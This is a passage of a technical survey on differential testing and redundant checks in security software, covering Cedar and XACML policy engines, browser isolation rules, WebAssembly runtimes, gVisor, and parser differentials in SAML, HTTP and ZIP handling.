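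Assessors seldom know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) treat this uncertainty conservatively in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby describe the method as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.0001 can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

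### What a model used only in testing provides

The product bound doesn't apply to Cedar as AWS deploys it, because Cedar's Lean model runs only in tests. If the Rust engine wrongly allows a request that no test covered, nothing stops that request. Sizewell's secondary system protects the plant because it runs on every real demand. The Lean model otherwise looks like a good candidate for B, since it is short and its developers have proved a lot about it.

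A perfect model gives testers a sound oracle. If the engine agrees with it on three million independent random requests, testers can be 95% confident that the engine fails on fewer than one in a million requests of the same kind. Littlewood and Rushby caution that a figure like this holds for real use only if the tests follow the frequencies of real use. Cedar's generators instead target odd inputs and unexplored code, which makes them better at finding bugs but worse at estimating a failure rate. An attacker will also look for inputs the generators miss.

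In principle, an operator could run the model beside the engine and deny whatever either of them denies. The model would take only a few microseconds per decision. Disselkoen and colleagues don't use Lean for the main production engine, mainly because few developers know it and the code it generates is hard to debug. Suppose the engine wrongly allows one request in a million, and the model has a 1% chance of ever wrongly allowing one. The bound on wrongly allowed requests would then be one in 100 million, plus C. But C would be substantial, because the two programs would share a parser, and any rule it misread would reach both in the same wrong form.

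An imperfect model would also add false blocks, which Littlewood and Rushby calculate separately. The claim of perfection would need constant renewal, because Cedar keeps changing as its developers add features, and Littlewood and Rushby hold that one fault found during final assurance destroys the claim. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that may fail but only extremely rarely. That probably describes a model that its team still edits more realistically than perfection does.

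### Engines without a proved model

Without such a model, testers can still compare engines with one another. XACML, an older standard for writing access rules, has several engines by different developers. In *Multiple-Implementation Testing for XACML Implementations*, Li, Hwang and Xie (2008) ran the same tests on several of them and took the majority decision as the expected one. An engine that returns a different decision may have a bug.

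XACML suits this method better than a plain allow/deny language because an engine can also answer that no rule applies or that an error prevented a decision. Two faulty engines may therefore give different wrong answers, which makes a wrong majority less likely. A wrong majority can still occur, as when six of eight TLS libraries rejected a certificate chain that the standard allows.

Official test cases also supply expected answers, but experts can dispute those too. In a 2008 message to the standard's mailing list, *XACML 2.0 Conformance Tests Questions*, the developer of the XACMLight engine credited the official tests with exposing a great many bugs in it, but questioned several of the expected decisions. One test expected "permit" although the request contained no role for the rule to match, and the developer argued that the answer should be "not applicable".

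Daoudagh, Lonetti and Marchetti (2020) derive the expected decisions from a graph that models how XACML evaluates a policy. Each path through the graph yields a test request and its expected decision. This removes the need for a majority vote, but a mistake in the graph would make the expected decisions wrong.

A more recent paper, Chernov's *Brain API* (2026), tests an engine that was not designed for Cedar. The engine checks an AI agent's options against an organization's rules. Chernov first tried it on a library of rules for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The rules are written in Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, and come with test cases and expected verdicts. Chernov's rule format could express 28 of the 49 policies. On the test cases he could encode, his engine matched 37 of 42 verdicts. All five differences involved exemptions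 that his format couldn't state properly. After he extended the format, the engine matched all 42, but this is weak evidence about new cases because the same cases had prompted the change.

Chernov then turned to Cedar and found a more serious flaw before running any requests. His engine allowed any request that no rule forbade, which is normal for Kubernetes. Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, so the engine would have ignored Cedar's permit rules and allowed almost any request. He corrected this and took an example policy for a streaming service. He generated all 81 combinations of user, action and resource in the example's data as requests, and used Cedar's own program to supply the right answers.

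The two engines agreed on 78 of the 81 requests. Chernov's engine denied all 71 requests that Cedar denied and allowed seven of the ten that Cedar allowed. The other three were false blocks, caused by time-limited rules that Chernov's format couldn't express. An engine that denied everything would have agreed with Cedar on 71 requests, or 88%, so the seven matching allows are more informative than the matching denials.

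The result covers only the rules Chernov could translate. Across Cedar's examples, his format could express 8 of 35 conditions. The main obstacle was rules that compare two things, like TinyTodo's rule 2, which compares a list's owner with the person making the request. Chernov also considered using Cedar's 7,600 published integration tests but found that their machine-generated policies were mostly trivial or bizarre. The tests are useful for finding bugs in a Cedar engine, but their policies don't represent rules an organization would write.

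### Different policies for the same need

In all these comparisons, the engines receive what should be the same rules, so a difference points to a faulty engine, a faulty translation or an unclear language definition. Even a perfect engine will enforce a badly written rule, and Cedar's security guide makes users responsible for writing policies that match their intentions. Comparison can also help users find badly written rules if several people write rules for the same need.

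A firewall's rules decide which network traffic may pass. The dissertation *A theory for the design and analysis of firewalls* explains that these rules are hard to write correctly because they can conflict, in which case their order determines the outcome. *Diverse firewall design* (Liu and Gouda, 2004) borrows from N-version programming and proposes that several teams independently write the rules from one written requirement, then compare the results. In a later version of the method, the teams also resolve every difference and agree on a single firewall.

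Suppose a firewall must let outside computers send mail to the company's server and must block a certain hostile network. One team puts the mail rule first, so mail from the hostile network gets through. Another puts the block first, which stops that mail. Neither team has misread the requirements, because they don't specify which rule takes priority, and only their owner can decide that.

The comparison finds every difference between the firewalls, whereas random testing finds only those its inputs trigger. The method doesn't rely on the teams' versions failing independently at run time, because only the agreed version is deployed. Like any differential test, it misses mistakes that all the teams make.

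Cedar's analysis tools can do the same for Cedar policies. Cutler and colleagues give an example from an application called TinyTodo. Its original rules let every user create lists and see which lists they own, but forbid interns to create any. Someone tidies these up by merging them into one rule that excludes interns. The tool finds a request that the original rules allow and the new rule doesn't, in which Aaron, an intern, tries to see which lists he owns. This change was presumably unintended. Torlak reports that such queries take a median of under 40 milliseconds to solve.

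People rarely write the same policy twice, but language models can now write a second version. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write policies for existing applications from the code, comments and documentation, without showing them the developers' own policies. Other models, from different companies, wrote test requests. In 20 applications, all of the developers' Cedar policies were valid and could be compared in full. Claude Sonnet 5's policies matched the developers' decisions on 86.5% of 1,450 requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's matched on 83.9%.

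The same kind of engine evaluated both sets, so the roughly 200 differing decisions come from differences in the rules, but they don't show which rules are wrong. In a photo-sharing application, the developers' policy let one named user view a public album, while the generated policy let any logged-in user view it. The album's name suggests that the generated rule may be closer to what the developers intended, but they may have wanted the restriction.

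Agreement fell to about 76% for both models when Mostofa and colleagues included applications where some of the developers' rules were invalid and kept only the valid rules. That figure is harder to interpret because removing a forbid rule can change the decisions of an otherwise sound policy.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from missing information. In a separate check on 12 applications, Mostofa and colleagues compared the generated policies with expected decisions that another model had written. Agreement was 91.9% when the policy writer had the code, comments and documentation, but 63.8% when it had only the code. The number of conditions also matters. In OpenFGA, a policy language based on relationships between users and objects, 82% of the test requests depended on at most one condition, and agreement with the expected decisions was at least 98%. In Cedar, more than a third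 of the requests depended on six or more conditions, and agreement was between 82% and 86.5%.

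## Browsers and WebAssembly runtimes enforcing the same isolation rules

A sandbox has to confine a program for as long as it runs, whereas a policy engine judges one request at a time. The most widely used sandbox is the web browser, which runs code from every site a person visits and must stop one site's code from reading another site's data. Several companies have built browsers that load the same pages, so researchers can run identical tests on them.

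### The same-origin policy

A web page's origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in its address. In its simplest form, the same-origin policy lets a script on one page read or change another page only if the two pages have the same origin. A script on a malicious page therefore can't read the user's email in a frame from another site.

*Same-Origin Policy* (Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka, 2017) shows that access between a page and a file it embeds depends on more than whether they share an origin. A script file from another site gets full access to the page that loads it. Scripts cannot access an ordinary image, even one from the page's own site. A page and a frame from another site can each read a few facts about the other, such as how many frames it contains. A server can also relax the rules with CORS, response headers that give other sites access to a file. An internet standard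 defines what an origin is, but no formal specification covered access between a page and what it embeds.

One study ran 544 test cases on ten browsers from six vendors. Each case embedded a file from the same domain or a different one in a web page, then checked whether the page or the file could read the other, change it or run scripts. At least one browser differed from the rest in 129 cases, or 23.7%.

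That share is a poor measure of the number of separate disagreements, because one difference in how a browser handles CORS can appear in many cases. Where an element supports CORS, the researchers combined three settings of the element with at least three values of one response header and three of another, which makes 27 or more cases. Over half of the 129 cases involved the element that loads style sheets, and nearly all of those were due to CORS. Another 44 arose because Internet Explorer 11 denied access to SVG images when a page drew them on a canvas, an area whose pixels scripts can normally read.

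Schwenk and colleagues blame the differences on the lack of a formal specification. This is plausible for many of the differences, since they cluster where a newer feature such as CORS interacts with older, unwritten rules. But CORS had its own published standard, and some differences look more like unfinished features. Safari 9, for instance, didn't display certain embedded SVG files unless the page declared their type, and Apple later changed this. Schwenk and colleagues don't say how many of the 129 cases a better specification would have prevented.

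In many of the differences, a browser refused access that other browsers allowed, which can break a page but doesn't expose data. In a more serious case, Internet Explorer and Edge let a page read another site's style rules without permission. Some sites send different style rules to logged-in users, so an attacker's page could detect whether a visitor was logged in to such a site. The researchers demonstrated this on a real service, and Microsoft acknowledged the bug.

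They advise vendors to follow the majority of browsers when results differ. That would make browsers more consistent, but where no specification exists, the majority's behavior would be correct only because vendors had agreed to follow it.

### Content Security Policy

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site sends with a page to tell the browser which scripts may run there. It protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into another site's page. If the policy allows only scripts from the site's own server, the browser should block a script that an attacker has written into the page. CSP has a written standard, but its third version was still a draft when researchers first compared browsers on it systematically.

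*DiffCSP* (Wi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) generated 1,006 policies and 25,880 web page fragments, each fragment containing a small script. It built the fragments from a grammar, a set of rules for combining known ways to run a script. A script can sit directly in the page, in a frame, in a link or in code that runs when an image fails to load, and the grammar can nest one of these inside another. By comparison, the Chromium project's tests for the same purpose consisted of 98 files.

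If a script ran, it sent a message to the researchers' server, so each combination of policy, page and browser gave one yes/no result. Comparing these results across three desktop and five mobile browsers revealed about 7.5 million discrepancies.

The researchers sorted the discrepancies with a decision tree, which splits cases by simple questions until most of those in each group have the same outcome. One branch collected 276,000 cases in which the server's response had the status code 100, all because Chromium ignored the policy on such responses. A full tree would have had 61,479 branches containing discrepancies. Limiting it to ten questions per branch left 525 branches for desktop browsers and 581 for mobile ones, which still covered more than 90% of the discrepancies. Two researchers worked through these branches in two days.

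Differential testing found 37 bugs in how browsers enforce policies on which scripts a page can run. Of these, 29 weakened security, including 27 that let an attacker run a script the policy should have blocked. Three of the 37 resulted from gaps in the standard. For example, a policy can approve a script by its hash, a short code computed from its text. The standard doesn't specify whether the hash of a script inside a link should include the prefix "javascript:", and some browsers included it while others didn't.

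Wi and colleagues count a bug separately for each browser that has it, so the 37 bugs correspond to 33 distinct behaviors. In their results, 27 affected one browser engine and six affected two. The standard was unclear in two of the six, so two engines shared a definite mistake in the other four. In one of these, Chromium and Safari failed to apply a page's policy to a frame after a script changed the frame's address in a particular way. Firefox handled this correctly.

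No behavior in the list affected all three engines, but differential testing would have missed any that did. It nearly missed one bug this way. A policy can contain one keyword that permits scripts written directly in the page and another that cancels this permission. With both keywords in a certain position, all three engines ran such scripts anyway. As in the 1986 experiment, different mistakes led to the same wrong result. Chromium failed to cancel the permission, while Firefox and Safari didn't support the canceling keyword there. The comparison revealed the problem only because the test script also loaded a second script, which Chromium allowed and the others blocked.

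The generated pages could trigger 46 of the 47 script-related CSP bugs reported since 2010. This is limited evidence that the tool is thorough, because the tool itself had found 18 of the 47 and its grammar drew on 28 known bugs.

### Three engines behind many browsers

Wi and colleagues tested eight browsers but only three engines. An engine is the part of a browser that interprets pages and enforces these policies. Chrome, Edge, Opera and Brave use Chromium's engine, Firefox and the Tor Browser use Gecko, and Safari uses WebKit. On the same platform, browsers with the same engine gave identical results, so testing Edge as well as Chrome revealed nothing new.

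Rautenstrauch, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later measured this more precisely in *Head(er)s Up! Detecting Security Header Inconsistencies in Browsers*. They tested 16 security-related headers, the lines in a server's response that carry CSP and similar instructions. They altered valid and invalid headers with changes such as extra spaces, different capitalization and stray characters. Of 177,146 tests, 5,606 (3.16%) gave different results in at least one of 16 browser setups. The next table shows how many tests gave different results between particular pairs of setups in early 2024, excluding two groups of tests with unstable results.

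| Pair of browsers | Engines | Tests with different results |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on iPad and Safari on Mac | Both WebKit | 61 |
| Chrome and Brave on Linux | Both Chromium | 88 |
| Chrome on Linux and Chrome on iPad | Chromium and WebKit | 2,595 |
| Firefox on Linux and Safari on Mac | Gecko and WebKit | 2,636 |
| Chrome on Linux and Safari on Mac | Chromium and WebKit | 2,648 |
| Chrome and Firefox on Linux | Chromium and Gecko | 2,921 |

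Chrome on an iPad behaves almost exactly like Safari because browsers there run on Apple's WebKit, so different product names don't mean that two browsers are independent. The differences between Chrome and Brave were all deliberate, since Brave rejects some settings that would tell a site too much about where its visitors came from. Three engines account for more than 97% of the market, so browser comparisons rarely involve more than three independent implementations.

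Rautenstrauch and colleagues traced the differences to 42 causes, 31 of them previously unknown. They classify 11 of the 42 as mainly affecting security and most of the others as compatibility problems. The 3.16% isn't comparable with the 23.7% from 2017, because Rautenstrauch and colleagues tested thousands of altered headers, while the 2017 tests were chosen to cover known edge cases.

One of the headers, X-Frame-Options, lets a site stop others from displaying its pages in a frame, where an attacker could trick users into clicking on them. The value SAMEORIGIN blocks all other sites, but some sites mistakenly send "SAME ORIGIN" with a space. Firefox used to remove the space and block the frame, while Chrome ignored the invalid value and displayed the frame. A developer who tested only in Firefox would have thought the site was protected. Firefox now follows the standard and ignores the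 value too, so the browsers agree, but sites with this mistake have lost the protection they had in Firefox.

The same fix exposed an error that the first comparison had missed because all the engines shared it. They had accepted a rare whitespace character in this header, contrary to the standard. When Firefox began to follow the standard, a second comparison showed that Chrome and Safari still didn't.

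Browsers don't necessarily converge as vendors fix bugs. From the versions tested in early 2024 to those tested in January 2025, the number of differences between Chrome and Firefox fell from 2,921 to 2,571. The number between Chrome and Safari rose from 2,648 to 3,812, mainly because Safari had changed how it reads malformed headers. The standard can also change to match a browser. When the researchers reported that Chrome departed from the standard on one point, the Chrome developer who handled the report, who was also an author of the standard, changed it to match Chrome.

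Having several browser engines helps find flaws and gives some assurance that a single flaw won't expose every user at once. It doesn't protect an individual user the way running two layers together would, because each visitor loads a page in only one browser. A flaw in Chromium exposes everyone who uses Chrome, even if Firefox would have blocked the attack.

### Comparing WebAssembly engines

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. Its designers made it for browsers, but companies now also use it to run untrusted code on servers and small devices. A WebAssembly runtime translates the program into machine instructions and should confine it to its own memory and the functions the runtime provides. The standard defines exactly what nearly every instruction does, so a difference between two runtimes is much stronger evidence of a bug than a difference over embedded images.

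The developers of Wasmtime, a runtime from the Bytecode Alliance, test it by fuzzing, which means running it on large numbers of generated inputs. As Wasmtime's *Fuzzing* guide explains, a generator turns random data into a test program, and the simplest oracle only checks that nothing crashes. A stronger one runs the program in a second engine too. The code in Wasmtime's *oracles.rs* compares the two as follows:

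1. It calls the same function with the same arguments in both engines.
2. If both calls succeed, the returned values must be equal.
3. If both calls fail, they must fail with the same error.
4. If only one call fails, it reports a bug, unless the standard allows engines to differ on that kind of failure.
5. It then compares the global variables and memory that the program makes visible to the outside.

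Wasmtime's developers first tested it against wasmi, a small interpreter, and the official reference interpreter, which follows the standard's definitions closely. *Add differential fuzzing against V8* (alexcrichton, 2021) proposed adding V8, Chrome's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly, because wasmi was unlikely to gain new features and the reference interpreter was too slow. V8 is fast and receives regular updates. Developers can also compare Wasmtime with itself under different settings, such as another optimization level. This reveals bugs in the optimizer but not in code that both configurations use.

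The reference interpreter's running time grows with the square of the length of a computation, as Trela (2024) explains in *WasmRef-Isabelle*. In *Agenda item 03-17* (2022), conrad-watt suggested replacing it with a faster interpreter whose core comes from a machine-checked definition of the language. Nine days later, conrad-watt submitted the code, which at first supported only WebAssembly's original features. Wasmtime can use such an interpreter in the same way that Cedar uses its Lean model. But Wasmtime's comparison code lists only wasmi, V8 and Wasmtime itself as engines, so the developers may no longer use the interpreter.

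### Removing differences that the standard permits

WebAssembly's standard leaves some results open. The most troublesome is NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Many bit patterns represent NaN, and the standard often lets an engine return any of several. Intel-compatible processors typically produce a NaN with a negative sign, and ARM processors one with a positive sign. A byte-by-byte comparison would report this permitted difference as a bug. If a program copies the bits into an integer and calculates with them, the difference can spread to every later result.

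In 2022, alexcrichton traced a reported difference between Wasmtime and the reference interpreter to the sign of a NaN. The main test generator already avoided this problem by giving each test program extra instructions that replace every NaN with one fixed bit pattern. The developers later did the same in tests of Wasmtime's compiler. In *Canonicalize NaN in cranelift-fuzzgen* (2025), alexcrichton called this the only reliable way to keep comparisons in those tests working, because a change in the Rust language was altering the bits of NaNs.

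They deal with other permitted differences by either not generating them or discarding the run. Before a comparison with wasmi, for example, Wasmtime's *diff_wasmi.rs* switches off features that wasmi lacks. The standard doesn't say how deeply function calls may nest before a program runs out of stack space, so one engine may stop where another continues. If either engine reaches such a limit, the comparison ends without a verdict.

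Every filter also hides some real bugs. If an engine produced a NaN that the standard forbids, the added instructions would replace it before the comparison. The comparison would also miss an isolation flaw that appears only when the stack is full, because those runs are discarded. Wasmtime's other tests, which look for crashes, might still catch that flaw.

Permitted differences are more common when programs use files, clocks or networks. WebAssembly programs outside browsers do this through a set of functions called WASI, whose specification often describes a function in a single sentence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WASIT*, sort the resulting harmless differences into four kinds:

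- One runtime hasn't implemented a feature yet.
- The program passes invalid arguments, for which the specification promises nothing.
- The specification explicitly lets each runtime choose.
- The specification doesn't mention the case.

The researchers' testing tool, WASIT, records every open file and connection, along with the number each runtime assigns to it, so it can match file 4 in one runtime to file 6 in another. They also spent ten hours adding about 170 lines of conditions to the specification. WASIT uses these to avoid certain calls, such as reading into an empty buffer.

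A ten-minute test measured the effect of the tracking by comparing WASIT with two earlier tools and a version of WASIT without it. The other three reported 3,997 inconsistencies, none of which was a real bug, and WASIT reported none. The filter's conditions came from earlier runs of WASIT on the same runtimes, so the result shows that the filter works but not that the runtimes had no other bugs.

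### Wrong results and escapes

A runtime can fail by computing a wrong result or by letting a program escape from the sandbox. Comparing a program's memory and return values across runtimes finds wrong results but can miss escapes. If a faulty runtime lets a program write to another program's memory, the first program's own memory and return values can still match those in the other runtime. The fault then shows only if the write causes a crash or a test specifically looks for it.

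Wrong results and sandbox escapes can still come from the same bug. For example, if a compiler miscalculates a memory address, a random test program may load the wrong number, which shows up when the outputs are compared. An attacker could use the same bug to choose an address outside the sandbox. Fixing bugs that cause wrong results therefore removes some possible escapes before anyone has worked out how to exploit them.

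Most published comparisons look for wrong results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of weak points in browsers, lists at least seven recent tools for testing WebAssembly software. As Hu and colleagues describe them, three of the best known differ mainly in where their test programs come from:

- WADIFF (2023) tests one instruction at a time.
- WASMaker (2024) takes real programs apart and recombines the pieces, much as frankencerts recombine certificates.
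- LWDIFF (2025), by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, has a language model extract rules from the standard and uses them to generate tests.

*WRTester* (2023), which appears to be an earlier version of WASMaker, reports 33 bugs in popular runtimes. According to *Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (2024), developers had confirmed 25 of them, including errors in memory checks and in converting between number types. None of the three tools was designed to test WASI, which programs use to access the host computer's files.

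WASIT does test it. After each call, it compares the returned values and the contents of the directory that each runtime has made available to the program. Over four months, it found 48 bugs in six runtimes:

| Runtime | Bugs | Sandbox escapes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Wasmer | 18 | 2 |
| Node.js | 10 | 0 |
| WAMR | 7 | 1 |
| Wazero | 6 | 0 |
| WasmEdge | 5 | 0 |
| Wasmtime | 2 | 0 |

In one of the escapes, a program running in Wasmer could create files outside its permitted directory. In the other two, a program could escape the directory through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Most of the remaining bugs were wrong results or crashes. In Wasmtime, for example, a program that appended data to a file and then requested its current position in that file always got zero. If it used that position for its next write, it could overwrite existing data.

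WASIT can miss escapes, so three escapes out of 48 doesn't show that they are rare. It compares only the answers the runtimes return and the files they leave in the permitted directory. If a program read a file elsewhere on the computer and the answers and files still matched, WASIT would not detect it.

Three of the six runtimes, Node.js, WasmEdge and WAMR, wrote data to the wrong place when a program specified a position in a file it had opened for appending. A majority vote among the six could therefore have been tied. Runtimes implement most WASI functions by calling the host operating system, so a quirk of the host can appear in several independently written runtimes. The developers of Node.js and WAMR decided not to fix this behavior. Hu and colleagues found, however, that developers generally took bug reports more seriously when they cited a difference from other popular runtimes rather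 than from a hypothetical specification.

Years of such testing haven't eliminated serious flaws. In 2026, the Bytecode Alliance published Wasmtime's largest-ever set of security advisories. The set was three times as large as the total for 2025 and doubled the project's all-time total of critical advisories. Wasmtime was already among the runtimes most heavily compared in such tests, and WASIT had found only two bugs in it, though some of the flaws in the 2026 advisories may have been in new code.

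### A sandbox that imitates Linux

WASI runtimes must behave like an operating system in most respects but refuse some operations that an operating system allows. Linux lets a program open a file by its absolute path, which starts from the top of the file system, whereas a WASI program should reach files only through directories it has been given. Node.js accepted absolute paths, which Hu and colleagues list as a bug.

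gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, faces this problem on a larger scale. It runs ordinary Linux programs without letting them talk directly to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When a program asks to open a file or a network connection, gVisor intercepts the request and handles it with its own code, which its developers wrote separately in Go. A flaw in the Linux kernel is then harder for the program to reach.

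gVisor has to behave like Linux for existing programs to work, so its developers run the same system tests on both. The Linux run checks that a test describes Linux correctly. If a test passes there but fails in gVisor, the cause is usually a missing feature or a mistake in gVisor.

Some differences are intentional. On Linux, a privileged program can load a module, which is code that becomes part of the kernel. gVisor blocks this because the code would no longer be confined. By default it also blocks raw network access, which would let a program forge details of the data it sends. Tests can check whether they are running inside gVisor and, if so, expect a different result or skip the case. These exceptions serve the same purpose as Go's list of known departures from the certificate tests.

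Comparing gVisor with Linux tests whether programs will work in the sandbox, but not whether the sandbox isolates them. If gVisor allowed a program to load a kernel module just as Linux does, the test would pass even though gVisor should have refused the request. Testing isolation requires someone to list the requests that gVisor must refuse.

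## When two parsers in one system read the same message differently

When one program checks a message and another acts on it, an attacker can use differences between the two programs, which nobody planned, to get around the check. Differences between gVisor and Linux in a test don't harm users, because each user's program runs on only one of them.

Each program contains a parser, the code that turns raw bytes into named values. A parser differential occurs when two parsers extract different content from the same bytes. Suppose a photo shop lets customers order up to ten prints without paying in advance. One program checks the orders and another runs the printer. One order gives the number of copies twice, first as 2 and then as 200. The checker uses the first value and approves the order, but the printer program uses the last value and prints 200 copies.

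Neither program is clearly wrong. The standard for JSON, a common format for such records, recommends that field names be unique but doesn't specify which value counts if they aren't. The shop loses money only because the two programs use different values. If both used the first, the shop would print two copies, and if both used the last, the checker would stop the order.

An attacker needs only an input that the system's two parsers read differently, whereas getting past two layers that must both approve an input requires finding one that both wrongly allow.

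Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, trace 18 examples to their causes. Some were programming errors. In others, the parsers disagreed about where a field ends. In one such attack, a certificate authority saw a name ending in the attacker's domain and issued the certificate, but a browser stopped reading at a null character in the middle of the name and displayed a bank's domain. Ali and Smith begin with a simple model in which both parsers receive a valid input, but in several of their examples both parsers accepted an invalid input and interpreted it differently.

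### Two XML parsers in one login library

The two parsers can even be in the same library. In SAML, a standard for single sign-on, an organization's identity provider tells other services who a user is. Services written in Ruby can check these statements with the ruby-saml library. In March 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described two vulnerabilities in ruby-saml that let an attacker log in as any user.

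The statement, called an assertion, travels through the user's browser, so the identity provider has to protect it from tampering. It computes a hash of the assertion, writes the hash into a block called SignedInfo, and signs that block. The signature therefore covers the assertion only indirectly, through the hash. The service has to check that the assertion matches the hash and that the signature matches the block containing that hash.

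ruby-saml used two parsers for XML, the format of these messages. One was REXML and the other was Nokogiri, and each check combined material from both.

| Check | Read by Nokogiri | Read by REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assertion match the hash? | The assertion | The hash |
| Does the signature match the block? | The SignedInfo block | The signature |

The first check used the hash that REXML read from the document, while the second verified the SignedInfo block that Nokogiri found. Both should have come from the same signature section, but a document could contain two such sections, and each parser could find a different one. An attacker could then supply a genuine signed block for the second check and a forged assertion with a correctly computed hash for the first. Both checks would pass, although the identity provider had never signed the forged assertion's hash.

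The attacker needed one genuine signature made with the organization's key. An ordinary account there would provide one, and in some cases the identity provider's public metadata also contained one. All versions of ruby-saml up to 1.17.0 were vulnerable, and GitHub's researchers found that an attacker could exploit the flaw in the widely used software development platform GitLab. GitHub was not using ruby-saml but had been evaluating it for its own logins.

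Two researchers noticed the two parsers while reading the code, and each found a different way to make them disagree. The first reported a working attack on November 4, 2024. The second attack came eight days later and defeated the fixes GitHub had planned for the first, because those fixes addressed only the difference that the first attack had used.

The repaired version, 1.18.0, came out on March 12, 2025, but still contained both parsers because removing one would have broken programs that depend on the library. GitHub considers the missing link between the two checks the more fundamental fault. If the library had taken the hash from the same block whose signature it verified, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. A service should also take the user's name only from the part of the document it has verified.

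### Web servers and proxies

A request to a large website usually passes through several proxies before it reaches the origin server, which produces the response. The proxies store copies of pages, distribute the load and block forbidden requests. They often send many users' requests over a single connection, so each program has to work out where one request ends and the next begins.

Suppose a request gives the length of its body as 010. A proxy that reads this as a decimal number forwards ten bytes. A server that reads it as octal, because of the leading zero, takes eight bytes as the body and treats the other two as the start of the next request. With a longer body, the leftover bytes could contain a complete request that the proxy never checked, which security researchers call request smuggling.

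*HDiff* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) automated the search for such differences. It derived a grammar from the text of the HTTP standard, used it to generate requests, altered them and sent them to proxies and origin servers. It then compared how the programs read a few parts of each request, such as the host name, the address and the body. Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The HTTP Garden* that HDiff discarded every request that caused no difference, even if one more small change would have caused one.

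The HTTP Garden combines 32 origin servers, 12 proxies and seven cloud services with a fuzzer that saves promising requests and modifies them further. Kallus and colleagues found 122 distinct discrepancies and judged 39 of them exploitable. Developers have fixed 68 of the 122. The researchers report that nearly all pairs of implementations of HTTP/1.1, the most widely used version, differ substantially. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities they list by program were in origin servers, and tools that look only at the proxies' output can miss these.

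Most differences are harmless, so the fuzzer applies two filters. It drops a difference if the standard permits both behaviors. It keeps the others only if the request still causes a difference after passing through at least one of the proxies. Proxies often correct malformed requests, and an error that no proxy passes on can't be used against the server behind it.

Kallus and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the standard. Its formal grammar binds only the sender, and a receiver may usually interpret a malformed message in any way. Ready-made functions for reading numbers add to the differences. The one in Python has accepted underscores between digits since version 3.6, so a server that used it could begin to misread lengths after a routine Python upgrade, with no change to its own code.

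Researchers disagree about who is to blame for these attacks. Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024) compared six proxies in *Gudifu* and argue that the attacks come from interactions between components that may each follow the specification. Kallus and colleagues hold every party responsible and want strict compliance. Their evidence mostly supports them, since at least one program broke the standard in each smuggling case they describe in detail. Testing each program against the standard could have found those faults, but it would not have shown which combinations were dangerous.

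Fixing one difference at a time works poorly here too. Kallus and colleagues reported a smuggling attack that relied on a stray line-ending character, which Node.js interpreted differently from three proxies. Node.js corrected its parser. Google and Akamai changed their proxies, but neither change prevented the attack, because each proxy still let the character through in a slightly different position.

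Gudifu compares every part of the requests that proxies forward, while earlier tools compared only the parts relevant to known attacks. In *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues also look for differences in how programs read servers' responses.

### ZIP readers

A ZIP archive describes its contents twice, once in each file's own header and again in a central directory at the end of the archive, which repeats most of the same information. If the two descriptions conflict, a mail scanner may examine one set of files while the recipient's computer opens another.

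*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP parsers in 19 programming languages and sorted the ambiguities it found into 14 types, ten of them new. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. The researchers built the test files to contain ambiguities, so the result doesn't show how often parsers disagree on ordinary archives, but an attacker can build such files too.

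Yufan You and colleagues blame the parsers' disagreements on an imprecise ZIP specification. They used its ambiguities to get past email gateways, impersonate extensions for the code editor VS Code and alter signed Java archives. With the archives, as with ruby-saml, the signature check passed, but the program then used content that the signature didn't cover.

A more precise specification would not have prevented every such attack. Android apps are ZIP archives, and Android used to verify them with a parser written in Java and unpack them with another written in C++. The format was clear about the length of each field, but a bug made the Java parser read one length as a signed number, so 65,533 became −3 and the parser looked for the app's data in the wrong place. As Ali and Smith explain, an attacker could make Android verify harmless bytes and install malicious ones.

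### Parsing once

The most direct remedy is to parse each message once and give the result to both components. In the photo shop, the checker would read the order as two copies and pass that number to the printer, which would never see the original text. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) found that 43 of 55 pairs of parsers for AI agents' tool calls disagreed about some repeated or disguised field names. It also found that parsing once and passing on the result stopped attacks that strict validation did not.

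Parsing a message only once is easy inside a single program. Separate programs have to exchange bytes, so the first must write its result out again and the second must parse that. The new text leaves less room for disagreement, because the first program writes each field once, in a regular form. But any field the first program doesn't recognize may get lost, and developers have to change both programs, which is difficult if the programs come from different companies.

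*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the different parsers and compares their readings instead. Each server adds a header with the address, host name and body length it used. The next server checks these against its own reading and closes the connection if they differ, so an ambiguous request meant to exploit such a difference fails.

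Body length was the hard part because HTTP lets a sender transmit a body in pieces, before it knows the total length. Waiting for the whole body would roughly double the transfer time at each server that waits. The standard allows extra fields after the body, but only one of the five products tested, HAProxy, passed them on, so the researchers put the length in an additional piece of the body itself. Operators also need to write rules for intended changes, such as when a proxy redirects requests to another host. The protection ends at the last server that supports the scheme.

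Signing requests would not achieve the same thing. Topcuoglu and colleagues note that in many of these attacks nobody alters the message in transit. The signature would be valid, but the servers would still interpret the message differently.

### Rewriting, rejecting and standardizing

A proxy can instead rewrite every message in one standard form. HAProxy already followed the standard, but its developers changed it to remove leading zeros from lengths after Kallus and colleagues explained that this would protect LiteSpeed, a popular server that read numbers with leading zeros as octal. The change did not protect users of LiteSpeed behind other proxies.

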